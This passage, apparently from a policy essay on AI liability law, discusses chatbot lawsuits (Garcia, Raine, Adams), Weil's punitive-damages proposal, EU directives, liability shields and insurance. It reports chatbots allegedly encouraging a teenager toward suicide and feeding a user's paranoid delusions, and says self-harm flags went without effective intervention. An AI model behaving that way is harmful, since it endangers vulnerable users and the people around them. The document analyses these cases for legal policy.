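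3. Each side makes the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath, which lawyers call discovery. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that defendants can face expansive demands for design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments even if they go on to win.
4. If the parties don't settle, a jury usually decides the facts and the amount of money. The judge rules on the law and gives reasons that a higher court can review.
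5. Other developers learn from the result. If one company loses $50 million because it skipped a $1 million test, its rivals have a reason to run the test.

A court decides only whether one company's virus test was good enough, and doesn't set a general standard for such tests. But it can find a whole industry careless. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a weak virus test by proving that its competitors' tests were as weak.

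### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October, she sued the app's owner, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court. According to court documents cited in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), one of the chatbots was encouraging him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death.

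The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the main claims proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as protected speech. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she also treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question remained open. The ruling was preliminary, and other courts do not have to follow it.

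On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. No jury decided whether the design was defective.

The case made some facts public. The complaint stated that the app had been rated suitable for children 12 and over until August 2024, and a court order described characters that stuttered and said "uhm" to seem human. Garcia also told Congress about the case. But the settlement terms are secret, and the public hasn't learned what the company's own tests showed about the danger to children.

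After settling, the families' lawyers praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety, according to Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*. They may well have meant it, but outsiders can't see what evidence persuaded them.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it at length with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. The complaint, as summarized in Orlins's strongly partisan *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If the figures are right, the system detected the danger but no effective intervention followed. Regulators would want to know about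 such a failure in any safeguard, and the public learned of this one from the family's lawyers.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, and that he had broken terms of service that forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company accused the family of quoting the chats selectively but filed the fuller logs under seal. The public has therefore seen only extracts from each side, without the record that would settle the dispute.

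In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. A single judge handling all 12 cases can avoid contradictory rulings and repeated demands for the same documents. But the order paused every case until the court system assigned that judge, so the Raines had to wait even though they had sued first.

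Families suing OpenAI over deaths have made product claims that could fail if the court accepts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software based service". In November 2026 it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

### From users to strangers

*Garcia* and *Raine* each concern what a chatbot said to one vulnerable person, not a catastrophe. The evidence is also unusually good, because the companies stored the full conversations. After a deliberate outbreak, investigators might not know whether the culprit had used an AI model, or which one.

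Two other sets of claims are closer to the virus example because they involve victims who were not users. The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, filed one of the 12 grouped suits. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the son's delusion that she was plotting against him. The other claims follow a mass shooting in Canada. On November 18, 2026, OpenAI told a federal court in California that it should not have to warn the authorities about violent threats as psychotherapists do (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

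The psychotherapists' duty goes back to *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns of a serious threat must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. If courts extend this duty to AI, a developer whose system flags a user asking how to grow a virus may have to act on the flag. Such an extension would matter more for catastrophic risks than anything at stake in *Garcia*. But *Tarasoff* protects people the therapist could identify as targets, so the duty might not cover an outbreak that could kill anyone.

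### Settlement, sealing and arbitration

Most material produced in discovery stays private unless someone files it in court or uses it at trial. A California judge may seal a court record only after finding an interest that outweighs the public's right to see it. Adam's medical history probably meets that test, but the case for sealing a developer's record of how often its safeguards failed is weaker.

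Arbitration can keep a dispute out of court. A private arbitrator decides the case, usually without a jury, a public hearing or a real right of appeal. OpenAI's terms for American consumers send most disputes to arbitration. At the Senate hearing where Garcia testified, another mother said that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration. But arbitration clauses wouldn't stop most victims of an outbreak from suing, because most would never have used the model or agreed to its terms.

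Social media litigation suggests how much a trial can add. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* expects the verdict to affect thousands of similar suits. Meta reached a large settlement with state attorneys general in August. The verdict probably wasn't the only reason, but it showed both sides what a jury might do, and *Garcia* provides no such evidence for chatbot cases.

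### Weil's punitive damages

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if a model helped kill a million people, its developer could never compensate the families. Before release, the company therefore has no financial reason to treat that disaster as worse than one just large enough to bankrupt it.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes charging for the risk earlier, in cases small enough to compensate. If an accident shows that the developer took a chance of something far worse, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, to reflect that chance. The simplest version of the calculation is:

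punitive damages = (chance of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

Suppose that when the company released its model, there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people. At $10 million per life, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion, so the expected cost was $1 billion. Suppose there was also a 5% chance of a near miss, and it happens. A user with no training makes a virus with the model's help, and three people die before doctors contain it. The court awards the families $30 million, then adds $20 billion, which is the $1 billion expected cost divided by the 5% chance of the near miss.

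On the day of release, a company that knew this rule would face a 5% chance of paying $20 billion, an expected cost of $1 billion, so it would have a reason to spend up to $1 billion to remove the risk. The expected cost of the ordinary award alone is only $1.5 million.

The result depends heavily on two probabilities that nobody can measure:

| Chance of the pandemic | Chance of the near miss | Punitive damages |
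|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | $200 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $20 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | $5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | $200 million |

Each side would hire experts to defend its preferred row. Jurors who had just heard how three people died might also overestimate how likely a pandemic had looked beforehand. Weil could reply that the figure is zero under the present rule, which is certainly wrong. That is a good argument for charging something, but it doesn't help a jury choose between $200 million and $200 billion. A company that can't predict the figure also can't decide how much to spend on safety.

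The rule could also encourage companies to prevent the accidents that reveal a catastrophic risk without reducing the risk itself. For example, a developer might block the requests that amateurs make but leave a skilled attacker's route open. Weil concedes this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes making the award depend heavily on how closely the risk of such an accident is correlated with the risk of catastrophe, so that companies would pay most for accidents whose prevention would also prevent a catastrophe. The court would then have to estimate this correlation as a third quantity.

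The incentive weakens further when a defendant can't pay. If the company has only $5 billion, a 5% chance of losing all of it costs an expected $250 million, a quarter of the intended amount. Character.AI, a defendant in this position, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, listing assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and hopes to use the process to resolve state investigations and private lawsuits together, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

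Another obstacle is the constitutional limit on punitive damages, which legislatures can't remove even though they can change many rules of tort law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is more than 600 times the compensation. Weil's best precedent is *TXO* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm.

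Weil would combine the punitive damages with strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. This part of his plan is much easier to put into practice, because a jury has less to decide than it does in a negligence case.

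Commentators disagree about how much liability can achieve. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants it at the centre. In *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, Anton Leicht doubts that liability would deter the leading developers at all. He argues that people who expect their next model to transform the world and make them enormously rich won't worry much about a slow lawsuit. He infers this from how developers talk, and their investors may worry more.

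### How legislatures widen the courts' role

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. It treats AI systems as products, which would settle a question that *Garcia* left in doubt and that OpenAI is contesting in *Raine*. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could all sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. The bill would also stop developers from using their terms of service to make customers give up their rights. States could keep stronger laws. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

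The European Union considered two liability directives and dropped one, the AI liability directive, which was proposed in 2022 to cover fault-based claims. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a provider's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

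The new product liability directive survived. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It changes the position of someone injured by AI in several ways:

- Software, including AI, counts as a product, and the developer is liable for a defect even if it was careful.
- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
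- The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
- A company can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

In the virus example, a bereaved family in Paris could ask a court to order the company to disclose its test results. The poisoner's crime would not by itself reduce the company's liability, but the family would have to prove that a defect in the model contributed to the death. The company could defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though some states may exclude this defence. This may become the main argument in court when a frontier model has abilities that surprise its makers.

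The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening tool will have to rely on other national or EU law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn directive would have given. Directives generally bind governments rather than companies, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to use the old rules until its parliament acts.

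### How shields narrow it

Liability shields, which protect companies from some or all lawsuits, vary in strength. A weak shield, as in Connecticut's pilot, helps a certified company in court without blocking the claim. A presumption of reasonable care, as in Ohio's bill, is stronger. The strongest end the case before a jury hears it. California's SB 813 originally proposed such a shield, but legislators reduced it to a clause about evidence.

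Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, is an example of the strong kind. It would protect developers from claims over errors that occur when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use an AI product to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish technical documentation, and the bill wouldn't protect those who were reckless. A patient could still sue the doctor, who may know much less than the developer about why the system failed. This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

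An older shield, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, protects websites from liability for what other people post. According to National Law Review, AI companies are unlikely to benefit from it because claimants challenge the chatbot's design rather than a third party's words.

Medical device law offers a sensible principle for liability shields, giving companies strong protection only after a public agency has examined the evidence and approved the product. In 1996 the Supreme Court let patients sue over a device that the FDA had cleared based on its similarity to an older one. In 2008 it blocked most state-law claims over devices that had passed the agency's full safety review. A developer that hires its own verifier, or publishes a document, has done much less to earn a shield. A shield based on an industry standard would also undo *T.J. Hooper*, because developers could protect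 themselves by agreeing on a weak test.

Leicht also points out that relying on a shield to bring companies into a voluntary scheme gives legislators a reason to leave the law unclear, which is bad for victims and careful developers alike. A shield attracts developers only if they fear the courts, and they fear them partly because nobody knows how the courts will treat AI.

### Making developers buy insurance

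A legislature can require developers to carry liability insurance, which would help pay damages if a developer were insolvent. AI Frontiers prefers this to developer-paid verifiers because the insurer risks its own capital. Suppose the law requires $1 billion of cover, and an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a loss that large. Before costs and profit, the insurer would charge $1 million a year. A developer with a tenth of the risk would pay $100,000. The insurer could also refuse cover until the developer fixed its virus test. If the law banned uninsured releases, the insurer's approval would work like a licence.

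The saving of $900,000 a year is small for a company that spends billions on AI. The insurer can lose no more than $1 billion, so it has little reason to distinguish an outbreak that costs $1 billion from a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. Under Weil's plan, as outlined by Harvard College (2026), the required cover scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would help, but no private market could insure the worst cases.

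Insurers are also hesitant to offer even modest cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they are adding AI exclusions to their policies and lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. It proposes a federal incident database to supply the data and a government backstop for catastrophic losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Under that Act, a reactor's owner buys $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of all reactors share further losses up to a total of about $16 billion, where liability is capped. Such a scheme guarantees some compensation, but the cap again removes the reason to prevent the worst accidents.

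Having money at stake does not guarantee that an insurer will assess risk carefully. AIG, then one of the world's largest insurers, sold protection on mortgage investments before 2008, badly misjudged the risk and needed a government rescue of up to $182 billion. An insurer can collect premiums on a rare disaster for years before it learns that it charged too little, and by then the managers who set the price may have left.

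Insurers would need access to the developer's tests as well. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a trade article, says that clients resist sharing internal data in case the insurer later uses it to reject a claim. Insurers may also prefer not to examine the data, because an insurer that finds a weakness and does nothing can be sued over it. Independent verifiers could help if insurers hired them, because they would then have to satisfy an insurer that loses money when the test is too easy. CSIS also wants governments to license such verifiers.

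Insurance does not work as oversight without liability, as Weil and Arnold point out in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). An insurer pays only what the developer owes, so if a legislature shields the developer from lawsuits, the insurer has little reason to care how dangerous the model is. Insurance also doesn't make oversight more open by itself, because the insurer's assessment is a private business document that a neighbour of the company has no right to see or object to.

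### What courts can and cannot do

Courts, unlike most of the overseers in earlier sections, must answer an injured person's complaint. A family with a valid claim can sue without an agency's permission, and lawyers who work for a share of the award make suing affordable, at least when the likely award is large. The judge has to explain the ruling, usually in public. Ordinary citizens on a jury can decide what counts as reasonable care, which is partly a value judgement of the sort that committees and verifiers make elsewhere without them.

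As Scherer noted, courts usually have to wait for harm. A judge can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, but the claimant normally has to show that a specific injury is imminent, and few people could show this about an unreleased model. Judges have no laboratory to run a virus test, and although American federal judges may appoint their own experts, they seldom do. A judgment binds only the parties, and two courts can reach opposite results on the same facts, as the French and German rulings on breast implants showed.

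Risks spread thinly across a population often have no claimant. State attorneys general can fill part of this gap. Eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Oregon followed on November 17 with a claim for at least $2 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that the suit includes a public nuisance claim, which lets a state sue over harm to the community in general. Attorneys general can demand changes as well as money, and most answer to voters.

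Oregon can point to children who have already used ChatGPT. But a state that sued over a virus nobody had made yet would have to persuade a judge that the danger itself was a nuisance, and probably only the developer would have the evidence.
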